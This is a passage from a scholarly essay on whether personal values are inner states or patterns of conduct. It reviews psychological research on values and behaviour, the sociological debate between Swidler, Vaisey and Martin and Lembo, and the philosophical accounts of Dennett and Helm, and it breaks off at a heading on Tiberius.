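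The profiles could not predict responses to a sixth situation. The landowner's profile, for example, does not show whether he has been responding to race or to power, so it cannot tell us how he would treat a white tenant who cannot check the books. We would need to know which features of a situation matter to him. Mischel and Shoda therefore proposed in 1995 that profiles result from a stable inner system of interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals, including values. So the researchers with some of the best evidence for patterns treated them as effects of something inside the person. A defender of a broad dispositional theory like Schwitzgebel's could answer that being prone to see a remark as an insult is also part of the pattern. The camp results are evidence against the idea that a person has the same level of aggressiveness, or by analogy of honesty, in every situation, but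 they do not show whether a more complicated inner state produces the profile.

### Stated values and reported behaviour

Researchers who favour the inner-state account usually ask people how important various things are to them and compare the answers with behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, did this for the ten types of value in Schwartz's theory, using common, recurrent behaviours rather than single acts. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

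Schwartz lists honesty under benevolence, so the landowner's professed value belongs to one of the groups most weakly correlated with behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly obscure the connection. In an office where everybody is expected to help a new colleague, people who care little about helping will behave much like everyone else. Nobody expects them to go rock climbing at the weekend, so those who go are more likely to value excitement. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a weak correlation may show either that a value has little influence or that a norm largely determines the behaviour.

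People's reports of their own behaviour can also make the connection between values and behaviour look too strong. Someone who likes to think of himself as adventurous may exaggerate both how much he values adventure and how often he does adventurous things. Bardi and Schwartz therefore also asked partners and peers to rate people's behaviour. Such ratings help, although a partner who has often heard someone describe himself as adventurous may be repeating his view of himself.

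A theory of inner goals should also predict which values conflict. Schwartz and Butenko (2014), in *Values and behavior*, tested this in Russia with nineteen narrower values. Before looking at the results, they chose a behaviour that should express each value. Eighteen of the nineteen values had a higher correlation with their own behaviour than with any other, and every value correlated negatively with behaviours that expressed opposing values. I think this is the best evidence here for the inner-state account, because the theory predicted how behaviours should relate to one another. A pattern theorist can describe the same structure but had no particular reason to expect it.

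Two other studies help to explain why the correlations are often low. In *Mental representations of values and behaviors* (2021), Coelho and colleagues found that people often connect one behaviour with several values. A student may work hard because she wants to do well, because her parents expect it or because she likes the subject, so her hours in the library are weak evidence of any one of these motives. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022), Lee, Bardi and colleagues found that the relation is stronger among people who consider a value more important, which an average across everyone hides. If most of a sample cares little about tradition, small differences in how much they care will hardly affect what they do.

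Oyserman adds that values predict behaviour when something brings them to mind, but may not otherwise. People who value loyalty and authority, for example, trust their government more when thinking about defence spending, but not when thinking about health care. This is an if–then profile in which the "if" is a person's state of mind. Adding this condition makes the theory more accurate but harder to refute, because a researcher can always say that a value which failed to predict anything had not come to mind. To avoid this, the researcher has to decide beforehand which situations will bring the value to mind.

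### How large the effects are

A 2016 meta-analysis combined the results of 111 studies on moral identity, which is how central people say being moral is to who they are. Its average correlation with moral behaviour was about 0.22. Correlations for personality traits are not clearly higher. A meta-analysis of 38 sources with 44,993 participants found that honesty-humility and openness correlated with behaviour that helps the environment at 0.25 and 0.21 respectively. These figures are within the range that Mischel criticised in 1968.

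The argument about averaging also applies to stated values. If a questionnaire on honesty correlated 0.22 with each of Hartshorne and May's tests, it would correlate about 0.40 with a child's average over ten tests. Inner-state theorists can therefore say, as Epstein did, that their critics expect too much from single acts.

On these figures, though, the child's record still predicts the next test better than the questionnaire does, with a correlation of 0.42 compared with 0.22. The comparison is rough, since the 0.22 comes from different people and different behaviour. If it holds, it favours patterns as a means of prediction, but it does not establish the constitutive claim. A doctor may predict next year's headaches better from last year's than from a brain scan, and still think that headaches have a cause in the brain.

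A more informative test would be whether people's stated values improve predictions of their behaviour once we know how they have behaved before, especially when their circumstances change. The sociologist Stephen Vaisey has looked for evidence of this general kind in surveys of American teenagers. A positive result would still be compatible with the theory that values are patterns in behaviour, if speech counts as part of the pattern, but it would refute the view that professed values have no bearing on what people do.

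Studies that follow people over time can also show whether values come before conduct. In 2016 Michele Vecchione and colleagues reported that children's values predicted their later behaviour and their behaviour predicted their later values. A child who helps a classmate because the teacher insists may come to care about helping. An inner-state theorist can accept this, as long as the value then has some effect of its own. For a pattern theorist, the child may simply be acquiring the value gradually, as helping becomes easier and more enjoyable and the teacher has to insist less often.

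### Telling a value from a habit, a trait or a norm

Even very consistent behaviour may not express a value. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Among people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema, those given stale popcorn ate about as much as those given fresh, although they did not enjoy it. In a meeting room, where they had no such habit, they ate less of the stale popcorn. The cinema itself seems to have prompted them to eat, whether or not they enjoyed it.

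Someone who values something should respond when their usual way of achieving it stops working. A man who recycles purely from habit will go on filling the green bin after he learns that the council burns its contents, but a man who values reducing waste will probably look for another way to do it, or at least be annoyed. This is the same test as for a regulating standard, and an observer can apply it without access to the man's private thoughts.

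Values are harder to separate from personality traits, because psychologists define traits in almost the words that a pattern theorist uses for values. According to Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi's *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (2015), the usual definition refers to "relatively stable patterns of behavior, thoughts, and emotions". They combined 60 studies, found that correlations between traits and values were consistent but not generally large, and concluded that the two are distinct. But people mostly describe what they are like in trait questionnaires, and say what is important to them in value questionnaires. The result shows that they answer these two kinds of question differently, but not whether importance is an inner state or a further pattern.

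A pattern theorist can say that the further pattern might include how people respond to their own conduct and to other people's. A shy man and a woman who values reserve may both say very little at parties. He might gladly take a pill that would make him talkative, while she would refuse it and may think less of people who chatter. Her quietness expresses a value partly because she responds in these ways. Neither the act frequencies that Buss and Craik counted nor the camp profiles included such responses, so a theory of values needs a wider range of evidence than either.

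Compliance with a norm is different again, and a natural way to detect it is to remove the audience and the penalties. Hartshorne and May came close to this in the self-marked test, where one of their own staff took the teacher's place and did not supervise the marking. A girl who left her wrong answers alone had less reason to fear punishment than she would have had with her own teacher watching. The test is inconclusive because she may have suspected a trick or may have obeyed out of habit. Parsons would add that people internalise norms. If she would feel ashamed of cheating in secret, she has at least some of what we mean by valuing honesty, however she came by it.

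We may learn more by changing the norm than by removing the audience. Suppose our landowner moves to a county where white landowners routinely cheat one another and nobody thinks worse of them for it. He will soon start cheating his white neighbours too if he had only been complying with local expectations. But if he values honesty among white people, he will keep paying them what he owes for a good while, and will probably complain about how landowners there treat one another.

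## The dispute in sociology over whether values guide conduct, 1986 to 2022

In *Culture in Action*, the American sociologist Ann Swidler (1986) attacked the assumption, which she found in Parsons, that culture shapes conduct mainly by influencing what people want. She thought that skills and habits explain more of what people do than values can. For example, a landowner who moves to another county takes his skills with him as well as his values. He knows how to keep a plantation's books, guess which tenants will complain and stay on good terms with the sheriff, and he may settle wherever these skills are useful.

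Swidler compared a culture to a "tool kit" of symbols, stories, rituals, habits and skills. People use these to build what she called strategies of action, which are general ways of organising a life, such as relying on relatives or selling one's skills in a market. A strategy need not be a conscious plan, and it can serve many ends. She thought that people put together longer lines of conduct, starting with parts they already have, rather than choosing each act separately as the best means to some end.

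If values guide conduct, people should respond to changed circumstances by keeping their ends and looking for new ways to reach them. Swidler's view predicts that they will keep their ways of acting and come to want different things. For example, if the price of cotton collapses, a landowner guided by a love of money should learn whatever trade now pays best. On Swidler's view, he is more likely to find another business in which dependent people owe him money, even if he earns less.

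### Poverty and the question "Who, me?"

Swidler's main example was a debate about why some poor people do not take the usual middle-class route through school to a steady job. The anthropologist Oscar Lewis had argued in 1966 that slum children absorb the values of a "culture of poverty" by the age of six or seven and are then not ready to use new opportunities. Elliot Liebow, who studied men on an American street corner, replied that they valued the same things as everyone else and were adapting to the barriers they faced.

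Surveys seemed to support Liebow. Poor young people said that they valued education and intended to go to college, and their parents said they wanted them to go. Swidler accepted this, but argued that classes could still differ culturally. If someone asked a slum youth why he was not pursuing middle-class success, she suggested, he might well answer "Who, me?" rather than "I don't want that life". To pursue it, he would need to know how to dress and talk, and how to tell from other people's reactions whether he was doing well. Someone who is expert at recognising loyalty and threats may put his friends before his own advancement because he already knows how to live that way, and learning another way would be very hard.

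Swidler imagined the youth's answer, and she said she was not judging the merits of the culture-of-poverty argument. The surveys measured only the values people said they held. A pattern theorist could say that a youth who regularly puts his friends first does value loyalty above success, and that Swidler has explained how he came to do so. She would partly agree, since she thought people come to value the goals their skills suit them to pursue. But she objected to using the value to explain the conduct, because she thought the skills explained both.

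Explanations based on skills can also be circular if the only evidence that someone lacks the skills for college is that they did not go. Swidler proposed testing her view by studying immigrants. If skills matter most, old people and those from secluded backgrounds should stay traditional longest, because they would have the most trouble learning new ways. If values matter most, the socially advantaged should stay traditional longest, because they have the most resources to protect what they care about. Old people may also be the most attached to their values, so comparing rich and poor immigrants of the same age would be more informative.

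### When doctrines and values do matter

Max Weber argued that Calvinists worked and saved with unusual discipline because they wanted proof that God had chosen them for salvation. Swidler pointed out that the discipline outlasted the doctrine. Benjamin Franklin had it without the Calvinists' anxiety about hell, and she saw traces of it in modern Americans who scrutinise themselves in pursuit of success or psychological health. The ends had changed several times, but people still organised their conduct by working on themselves. Swidler thought that calling this a lasting value of individualism would miss the point, because Americans use the same individualistic methods to build communities.

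She thought that beliefs can direct conduct in what she called unsettled periods, when people are learning new ways to live and may look to an explicit doctrine for guidance. Members of a new religious cult may wear orange, share their property or dissolve their marriages because their beliefs require it. In settled periods people already know how to act, so they can easily profess ideals they don't follow.

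Swidler thought that personal values predict conduct better in settled lives than in unsettled ones. She cited Kathleen Gerson's study of American women, whose early plans and values had little influence on their later choices about work and family. A first job that went well or a relationship that failed mattered more. A cult has a detailed doctrine and members who enforce it, whereas a young woman deciding between jobs has only her own priorities. Once a woman has a career and children, Swidler thought, a settled view about whether excitement matters more than security may help her choose among the options that come up. Values can therefore "fine-tune" an established way of life, but they do not set its direction.

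Swidler acknowledged a debt to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "habitus" for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from past experience and apply to new situations. In a passage that Swidler quotes, Bourdieu described the sense of honour as "nothing other than the cultivated disposition" that lets a man respond to challenges in countless ways no rule prescribes. This is close to a constitutive claim about honour. On Bourdieu's account, a man's honour consists in being able and inclined to answer an insult properly, without first consulting a belief about honour to work out how. The disposition is partly bodily, so it presumably shows in how he stands and looks at people.

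### The teenagers who could not explain themselves

Stephen Vaisey agreed with sociologists such as Swidler about what people say, but thought they were wrong to conclude that nothing like a value motivates them. *Motivation and justification* (2009) sets out his two-level model. At the discursive level, people explain and defend what they do, often afterwards. At the practical level, they react quickly to situations and usually cannot say why, much as a fluent English speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule.

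If motives work mostly at the practical level, a long interview is a poor way to find them, because it tests how well people can explain themselves. Letting people recognise an answer might work better. Vaisey used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed American teenagers in 2002 and 2003 and again about two and a half years later. In the first survey, the teenagers reported how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right or wrong. They could choose to do what would make them happy, do what would help them get ahead, follow the advice of a parent or another adult they respected, or do what they thought God or scripture said was right.

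In interviews, the teenagers could not state clear principles of moral judgement, but their choice among the four answers strongly predicted later behaviour such as drug use and cheating at school. Because they chose their answers first, the result counts against the view that professed values are only stories people tell after they act.

Teenagers' answers can predict their later conduct without describing its causes. A fourteen-year-old who already smokes marijuana may say that she does whatever makes her happy because that accurately describes her life. Her answer would then predict her later conduct only because both reflect the same habits. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare teenagers with similar past behaviour, preferably after they leave home.

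### Do people change their minds?

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Either many people had changed their minds, or people who held the old view had died and younger people with different views had replaced them. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for evidence of which process is more common.

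Kiley and Vaisey compared two models. In the active updating model, a person revises her most recent view in light of new experience, and the revision lasts. In the settled dispositions model, she has a baseline acquired earlier in life. Events may shift her answer for a while, but it tends to return to that baseline. Kiley and Vaisey connect the first model with pragmatism, including Swidler's later work, and the second with Bourdieu.

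Telling these apart takes at least three surveys of the same people. Suppose a woman is asked whether a working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). She answers 4 in the first survey and 2 in the second, two years later. If she has changed her mind, the best prediction for the third survey is 2. If her view is settled and both answers varied around it, the best prediction is their average, 3.

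Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation. With *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ for a person's three answers, the expected third answer is

E(*y*₃) = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁.

The number *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If it is 0.5, the first answer is as informative as the second, which is what settled dispositions imply. A value closer to 1 is stronger evidence that changes last. The number *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. If *α* is 0, *β* is 1 and *φ* is 0.75, the prediction for the woman would be 2.5.

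They applied this to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better than active updating. Most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and for high-profile issues and public behaviour such as attending church or belonging to a party.

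The method has a bias towards this conclusion. If a woman misreads the question one year and answers correctly the next, her answers look like a temporary change followed by a return to her baseline, so errors pull *φ* towards 0.5. The equation also doesn't detect a change that moves everybody the same distance in the same direction, because *α* absorbs it. But a few people who change a great deal can raise *φ* even if most do not change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to more than 500 questions from the same survey and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people acquired before adulthood.

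Four years is a short time in which to observe someone change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) notes that studies which follow people for longer have found changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Lersch used six long-running studies to develop a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but people can still change later.

A dispositional pattern account needs this kind of stability because it treats a value as a lasting tendency. But a stable disposition may be weak. A man who cares little about foreign aid might give answers that vary around the same average for decades. Even someone with a strong and stable tendency to answer a question in a certain way may not tend to act on that answer.

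Swidler expected ways of acting to outlast ends, but in these surveys people who changed their social behaviour were more likely to stay changed than people who changed a private attitude. Churchgoing is only a small part of a strategy of action, however, and most of the respondents were probably leading settled lives. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that groups and institutions help to maintain a new behaviour. For example, other church members would notice if a woman who had joined stopped coming, but not if her opinion of working mothers changed back.

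### Too high or too low

In 2015 the sociologist Andrew Miles wrote that values had been "languishing in the sociological shadows" and deserved more attention. Martin and Lembo quote this at the start of their critique, which argues that sociology would do better without the concept of values. They think researchers have responded to cases like Myrdal's landowners in two unsatisfactory ways.

Martin and Lembo call the first response elevation. When professed values predict little, the theorist elevates them to ideals that people look up to but often fail to follow. If a man who praises honesty cheats, the theorist concludes that a local norm or some other value must have outweighed his honesty. They compare values used this way to proverbs. "He who hesitates is lost" and "Look before you leap" can together fit anything a person might do, if we cite only the one that fits. Swidler had made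 the same point about proverbs when describing her tool kit.

Comparing values to proverbs is unfair to Schwartz's theory, which, unlike a collection of proverbs, predicts which values should conflict. The Russian study of nineteen values found the predicted conflicts in people's behaviour. The comparison is a better criticism of theorists who bring in a competing value only after seeing what someone did.

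Values might help people persuade each other, even if they rarely guide the people who hold them. Martin and Lembo knew of no research on whether anyone uses values this way in everyday conversation, and doubted that many people talk about their values unless a researcher asks. Politicians and hospital managers often talk about values, but a tenant is more likely to say "You owe me forty dollars" than to appeal to the value of honesty.

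They call the second response submergence. This is the idea of values in use, which they ridiculed with the examples of the leech and the rolling rock. It places values so deep inside the person that a failure to live up to professed values can never count as evidence against the theory. They also found an inconsistency in how researchers use the results. Sociologists often defend values as the moral side of human motivation, in contrast to economic self-interest, but the standard questionnaires count wealth and pleasure as values.

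One of those questionnaires, by Schwartz, doesn't ask about values directly but describes an imaginary person and asks how much the respondent resembles that person. Martin and Lembo object that it is unsurprising when people who say they are the sort of person who does something then do it. They think such questions measure part of personality. In one study they discuss, young Black men out of work and school were twice as likely as others to say they liked taking risks, and the researcher interpreted this as a difference in values.

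Martin and Lembo read Vaisey's result in the same way, though they call the findings impressive. They think the teenagers recognised themselves in a set of types, as a witness picks someone out of a police line-up (an image they take from Vaisey). I think the charge of triviality is weaker here. Researchers learn little by asking whether someone likes risks and then finding that he takes them, but the question the teenagers answered mentioned neither drugs nor cheating. We could call what it measured a value or a part of personality, depending on how we draw that line, but Martin and Lembo have not shown that the measure explains nothing.

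Martin and Lembo also try to explain why values seem so obviously real to educated people. They argue that values come up mainly when people have to justify themselves. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had pointed out in 1940 that people give different motives for the same act in different settings. When the anthropologist Jane Collier first studied a Spanish village in the 1960s, people explained what they did with a shrug or by mentioning tradition. By the 1980s, the young adults felt they had to present any action as a conscious decision based on their own principles. Middle-class parents train their children to give reasons. Martin and Lembo suspect that sociologists, who are good at giving reasons themselves, believe professionals' explanations too readily and poor people's not readily enough.

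This is a good reason to distrust interviews as a way of comparing the values of rich and poor people. But people who cannot justify themselves may still have values, and the inarticulate teenagers in Vaisey's study are some evidence that they do.

### Interests instead of values

Martin and Lembo want to replace values with interests, by which they mean more than advantage or profit. On their account, having an interest in something and taking an interest in it are the same kind of relation between a person and an object. The person's mind is directed at the object, she pays attention to it, and she extends her sense of herself to include it. A parent, for example, may find her child's bleeding more upsetting than her own. In experiments, people remember objects better when they believe they own them. Such experiments give researchers evidence of an interest without relying on the conduct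 that the interest is supposed to explain.

Martin and Lembo return to poverty for their main application. In 2010 Vaisey studied how much education American teenagers wanted, as opposed to how much they expected to get, and other writers took the results as evidence that the poor have different values. Martin and Lembo accept the main findings but doubt that a wish for less schooling is a value. School is often boring, especially for a pupil who keeps getting bad marks and sees no job at the end of it. A pupil who finds a subject interesting works at it for longer, gets better and becomes more interested, while one who starts badly may never enter this cycle. This explanation connects pupils' feelings about school with what school offers them, and a head teacher could test it by changing the lessons.

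Martin and Lembo's account also fits the landowner. He has extended himself to his family and white neighbours, so their troubles feel partly like his own, but he has no such interest in his tenants. We don't need to decide whether he "really" values honesty. But some people, out of what Sen called commitment, deal honestly with strangers they will never see again and care nothing about. Martin and Lembo would have to identify an object that interests these people, and if that object is fairness, they have brought back something very like a value.

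Martin and Lembo's account also has difficulty with the prisoner who wants to be free. They do not speak of an interest in being in some state, such as being healthy or wealthy, because they think this does not match anything in the person's experience. By that rule, the prisoner can have an interest in the sea or in his daughter but not in being free, even though being free may be what he thinks about every night.

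Martin and Lembo also say that there is no known gap between people's expressed interests and what they do, whereas there is one for values. This seems too optimistic. A man can believe, and tell his friends, that he is fascinated by opera, yet never go to one or listen to any. Since Martin and Lembo define an interest by what the person would attest to, they cannot simply reply that he is not interested. Their concept is partly an inner-state account, because it depends on experience, and partly a pattern account, because attention and care show over time in what someone does.

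In the subtitle of his 2021 essay *Welcome to the Real World*, Vaisey proposed "escaping the sociology of culture and cognition", the field to which much of this research belongs. Martin and Lembo replied in March 2022 with *Response to Vaisey*. The two sides' positions on the evidence about teenagers and survey panels are closer than the titles suggest. Both accept that people have fairly stable tendencies they often cannot explain. Vaisey counts some of these as personal culture, a term he and Kiley use for values, attitudes and dispositions, while Martin and Lembo would rather describe them as interests and personality.

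### Studies of valuation

Other sociologists have stopped looking for values and instead study valuation, the process by which people come to treat something as good. Steinert (2023), in *Sociology and Value*, calls this a "pragmatist turn" because it goes back to Dewey. Martin and Lembo grant that such research avoids the problem they find in values, but they say it does not solve it. They seem to reason that a sociologist can describe in detail how people rank apples without settling whether explaining what people do requires anything besides the people and the apples.

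Stefan Bargheer's comparison of bird conservation in Britain and Germany is a useful test of whether values guide conduct. *Value change and the pragmatist theory of morality* (Bargheer, 2022) defends the earlier book that made this comparison. In Britain, people came to care about birds through birdwatching, which Bargheer treats as a collecting game. In Germany, conservationists at first protected birds because the birds ate insects that damaged crops. British campaigners accordingly talked about beauty and enjoyment, while Germans talked about usefulness or, if they disliked that argument, about a moral duty to protect birds for their own sake.

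Both countries had all of these ideas available, since German romantics had written a great deal about the beauty of nature and British industrialists knew about usefulness. Bargheer concludes that what people did with birds determined which ideas they took up. He rejects the suggestion that a general love of nature motivates birdwatchers, and points out that they happily visit rubbish dumps and sewage works if the birds are there. The bald eagle was a national symbol and appeared on American coins and banknotes, but guns and pesticides still brought it close to extinction.

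Bargheer's account largely escapes both halves of Martin and Lembo's critique. He does not rely on lofty principles to explain what birdwatchers do, and a researcher can establish that people collect sightings of birds without first knowing whether they will campaign to protect them. He also answers the question that Martin and Lembo say such studies leave open, since he denies that any general environmental ethic lies behind these separate concerns. His birdwatchers even look like good examples of what Martin and Lembo mean by interest, because their attention to a bird grows into attachment.

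One objection is that the British may have taken up birdwatching because they already cared more about birds, in which case the value came before the practice. Bargheer's own history also records that the study of birds as pest controllers collapsed in Germany in the 1960s, but the arguments that had grown up around it persisted. The British approach took decades and a conflict between generations to replace them. This gives some support to two critics in the same exchange who complained that Bargheer gives culture too little independence.

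Dewey wanted people to appraise what they care about, as well as understand how they came to care about it. A sociologist of valuation can report that German conservationists thought they had a duty to birds, and explain why British ones seldom said so. But a farmer about to drain a marsh needs to know whether there is such a duty, and he cannot learn that from the history of birdwatching. Martin and Lembo think moral persuasion is possible without values, and suggest that an appeal to fairness works best in English-speaking societies, so a campaigner who wants to save the marsh might try that.

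## Valuing as a pattern of emotion, judgement and shared practice, 1991 to 2018

The sociologists disagree largely about which of people's stable tendencies to call values. A sceptic could first ask whether the tendency an observer reports exists at all. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for this in *Real Patterns* (1991). He was writing about beliefs, which he considered roughly as real as centres of gravity, but the test applies to patterns of any kind.

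### When a pattern is real

A picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, but describing the bars takes far fewer. If a faulty printer has given some dots the wrong colour, the sender can describe the bars and then list the exceptions.

Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For the picture, this means

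bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions < 900.

If nine dots are wrong, giving the position of each takes about ten bits, so listing them all adds only about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the shortest list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, but describing the bars still saves a little. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing, because the picture is effectively random.

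A description can also be useful when it leaves out the exceptions. Someone who bets on the colour of the next dot by assuming the bars continue, and who allows for some losses when working out the odds, will do better than chance.

The same test works for a value. Suppose the landowner has settled 300 accounts in his life. "He pays white people what he owes and cheats Black tenants, except in these five cases" is much shorter than a ledger of all 300, and a neighbour could bet on it profitably. The test also makes precise Martin and Lembo's complaint about theorists who keep adding exceptions. Every exception lengthens the description, and once it is as long as the ledger, the theorist is no longer describing a real pattern in the settlements.

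Many real patterns are not values, though, such as the landowner always settling in December or the easily compressed path of a rolling rock. Attributing a value means adopting what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is to interpret something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. He illustrated how much work this can save with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours switched on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. In principle, somebody could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess, though it might need about ten trillion cells on a screen some three kilometres across. An observer could predict its play by applying the rule to every cell over many thousands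 of steps, or by working out the best chess move. The second method sometimes fails, but it is far quicker.

This suggests an answer to Martin and Lembo's leech example. "It values skin" is no shorter than "it moves towards skin" and predicts nothing more, so describing the leech in terms of values adds nothing. Describing the landowner that way may add a good deal, because "he values honesty among white people" also covers what he jokes about, whom he invites to dinner and what would shame him.

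### Two patterns in one life

Different observers can find different real patterns in the same conduct. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. To adapt his example to values, let Jones think that Ella cares most about loyalty to her friends, and let Brown think that she cares most about a quiet life. These usually lead to the same predictions. Over a hundred bets, their records might look like this:

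| | Number of bets |
|---|---|
| Both right | 80 |
| Both wrong | 8 |
| Only Jones right | 6 |
| Only Brown right | 6 |

Each of them is right 86 times. If nothing distinguishes the cases Jones wins from those Brown wins, neither can learn from the other, and each will treat the losses as noise. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct, even when the two disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. Some interpretations are still plainly wrong, such as one that can be saved only by supposing that Ella mistook bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

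The philosopher Jerry Fodor expected brain research to settle such disputes. He thought that beliefs are structures in the head, and that conduct shows them imperfectly because other processes interfere, as the faulty printer interfered with the bars. Dennett replied that an orderly pattern need not come from an orderly source. He printed a second set of bars by the opposite process, scattering dots more thickly in some places than in others and then sharpening the contrast until edges appeared. If people's conduct gets its order in a similar way, examining Ella's brain will not show her loyalty more clearly than the way she lives does.

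Dennett may be right about two outside observers who have made a bet, but Ella's position is different because her own judgement is part of what they are trying to describe. If she wonders whether she has been a loyal friend or has merely been avoiding arguments, she can decide which kind of friend to be, and her decision may change what she does in the next argument.

### The perfect actor

An undercover police officer spends six years in a group that campaigns to save a forest. She attends every meeting, chains herself to trees and weeps when the loggers come. Her fellow campaigners can sum up everything they have seen her do by saying that she values the forest, and can use this description to predict what she will do next week. By Dennett's test they have found a real pattern, even though she does not care about the forest.

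The campaigners have seen only some of the data. The officer also sends reports to her superiors, and would leave tomorrow if they told her to. "She is doing her job" accounts for the reports, the meetings and what she would do if her orders changed. So she is a problem for anyone who judges values from a public record, but not yet for a theory that includes dispositions.

A critic can make the case harder by imagining a perfect actor who has no superiors, writes no reports, and would keep up the performance in every possible circumstance, even alone among the trees. A theorist who counts only outward conduct, actual and possible, has to say that she values the forest. This has some plausibility, since someone who would go to prison for the trees and never stop defending them looks very like a convert. But she might still lack a convert's feelings, and only pretend to be relieved when the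 loggers go home.

If feelings are part of the pattern, as they were in the prisoner's case, then the actor lacks part of it, and a pattern theorist can deny that she values the forest. The theorist still has to explain why relief should matter so much, since it is only one of the many things the campaigner does and experiences.

### How emotions make something matter

The philosopher Bennett Helm answered this in *Emotional Reason* (2001) and restated his answer more briefly in a later essay, *Emotions and Motivation*. The essay starts with caring, which the chess player in the Game of Life lacks. A chess computer pursues checkmate but does not care whether it wins, just as a thermostat corrects the temperature without minding the cold. For Helm, a thing has import to someone when it matters to them, so that they find it worth attending to and acting for. A man who rarely notices dirt cannot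 truthfully say that a clean house has import to him.

Helm's example is a father who cares about a clean house and whose children tread mud into it. Each of the father's emotions has a target, which is what he is angry at or afraid of, and presents that target in a certain way. Each emotion also has a focus, the thing whose importance makes sense of the emotion. In every row of this table, the focus is the clean house.

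| What happens | Emotion | Target | How he feels the target to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children tread in mud | Anger | The children | Offensive |
| Guests are due in an hour | Fear | The prospect of a dirty hall | Dangerous |
| He finishes mopping in time | Relief | The danger he has escaped | No longer a threat |
| The house stays clean all evening | Joy | The clean house | Worth celebrating |

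For Helm, feeling one of these emotions commits a person to the others, which is a stronger connection than usually occurring together. If the father is angry about the mud, he ought to worry about the guests, be relieved when the floor is clean, and want to do something about the mud, such as buying a doormat. The pattern is projectible, meaning that it extends to new situations, and rational, meaning that he ought to continue it. Helm holds that for the house to have import to the father just is for it to be the focus of such a pattern. This is a constitutive claim, but the pattern includes what the father ought to feel as well as what he does feel.

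Suppose the father shouts at his children about the mud, but then feels no worry or embarrassment when the guests arrive and the hall is still filthy. On Helm's account he has made a mistake, like someone who believes both that all the guests are vegetarian and that one of them would like the beef. A pattern theorist can therefore describe a lapse as an error by the standard of the person's other feelings, whereas a count of the father's emotions would record nothing at that moment. He may have an excuse, such as being distracted by something more important, and a few isolated failures do not show that he has stopped caring.

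If the father hardly ever feels anything about the house except anger at his children, his emotions probably have a different focus, perhaps obedience. An observer could check by watching how he reacts when the children tidy up without asking him. He might be upset if he cares about being in charge, but he would have no reason to be if he cares about cleanliness. Emotions could settle some of the rivalries between interpretations that Dennett described, because two values that lead to the same acts often call for different emotions.

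Emotions can also be wrong about their targets. The father's anger is unwarranted if somebody else brought in the mud. But a person's judgement does not always overrule their feelings. Helm describes walking down an unfamiliar street at night, feeling afraid and telling himself that he is perfectly safe. If the fear persists, perhaps he should reconsider his judgement that he is safe. In creatures who can make such judgements, emotions, desires and judgements together form what he calls a single evaluative perspective. If they generally fail to support each other, there may be no clear fact about what matters to the person.

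The cotton landowner's praise of honesty is a judgement of this kind. If he sincerely thinks that honesty matters, he is committed to feeling guilty when he cheats and indignant when a neighbour does. He feels neither when the victim is a Black tenant, so on Helm's account his perspective is defective, unless he meant only honesty among white people.

### Is the account circular?

The father's anger is warranted only if the clean house has import to him, but it has import to him because of his anger and the emotions that go with it. Helm accepts that this is circular but denies that the circle is vicious. He says that import and the emotions depend on each other, and that nobody can understand one without the other. He had already argued in *Constituting import*, a chapter of the 2001 book, that import has an objective side as well as a subjective one. Someone who feels an emotion is pleased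 or pained by how things stand, and does not make them matter just by deciding that they do.

A crossword solver checks each answer against the words that cross it, and those words against others, without treating any single answer as the foundation. Similarly, an observer who has seen the father's anger and relief can predict embarrassment when the guests arrive, and the prediction can fail. The account therefore avoids the kind of circular reasoning that Hawley found in the study of the New Mexico drought.

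But a crossword also has clues, and without them a solver could fill the grid in many consistent ways. Similarly, a man might fear for his collection of bus tickets, rejoice in it and rage at anyone who touched it, with no feeling that conflicted with the others. Another man might have equally coherent feelings about the purity of his race. Helm distinguishes what does have import to someone from what ought to, and he means the coherence of a person's feelings to settle only the first. The circle therefore seems harmless in an account of what someone values, but it cannot by itself show that a coherent set of feelings has the wrong focus.

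Another worry concerns people who stop feeling much. A woman with severe depression may go a year without feeling pride when her daughter plays well at a concert or dismay when she falters. Helm can plausibly say that the woman is failing to respond as she rationally should, and she would probably agree. But on his account, her pattern of emotions is what commits her to responding. The longer the numbness lasts, the less of that pattern remains, yet few people would conclude that her daughter no longer matters to her.

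### Tiberius on values that suit a person

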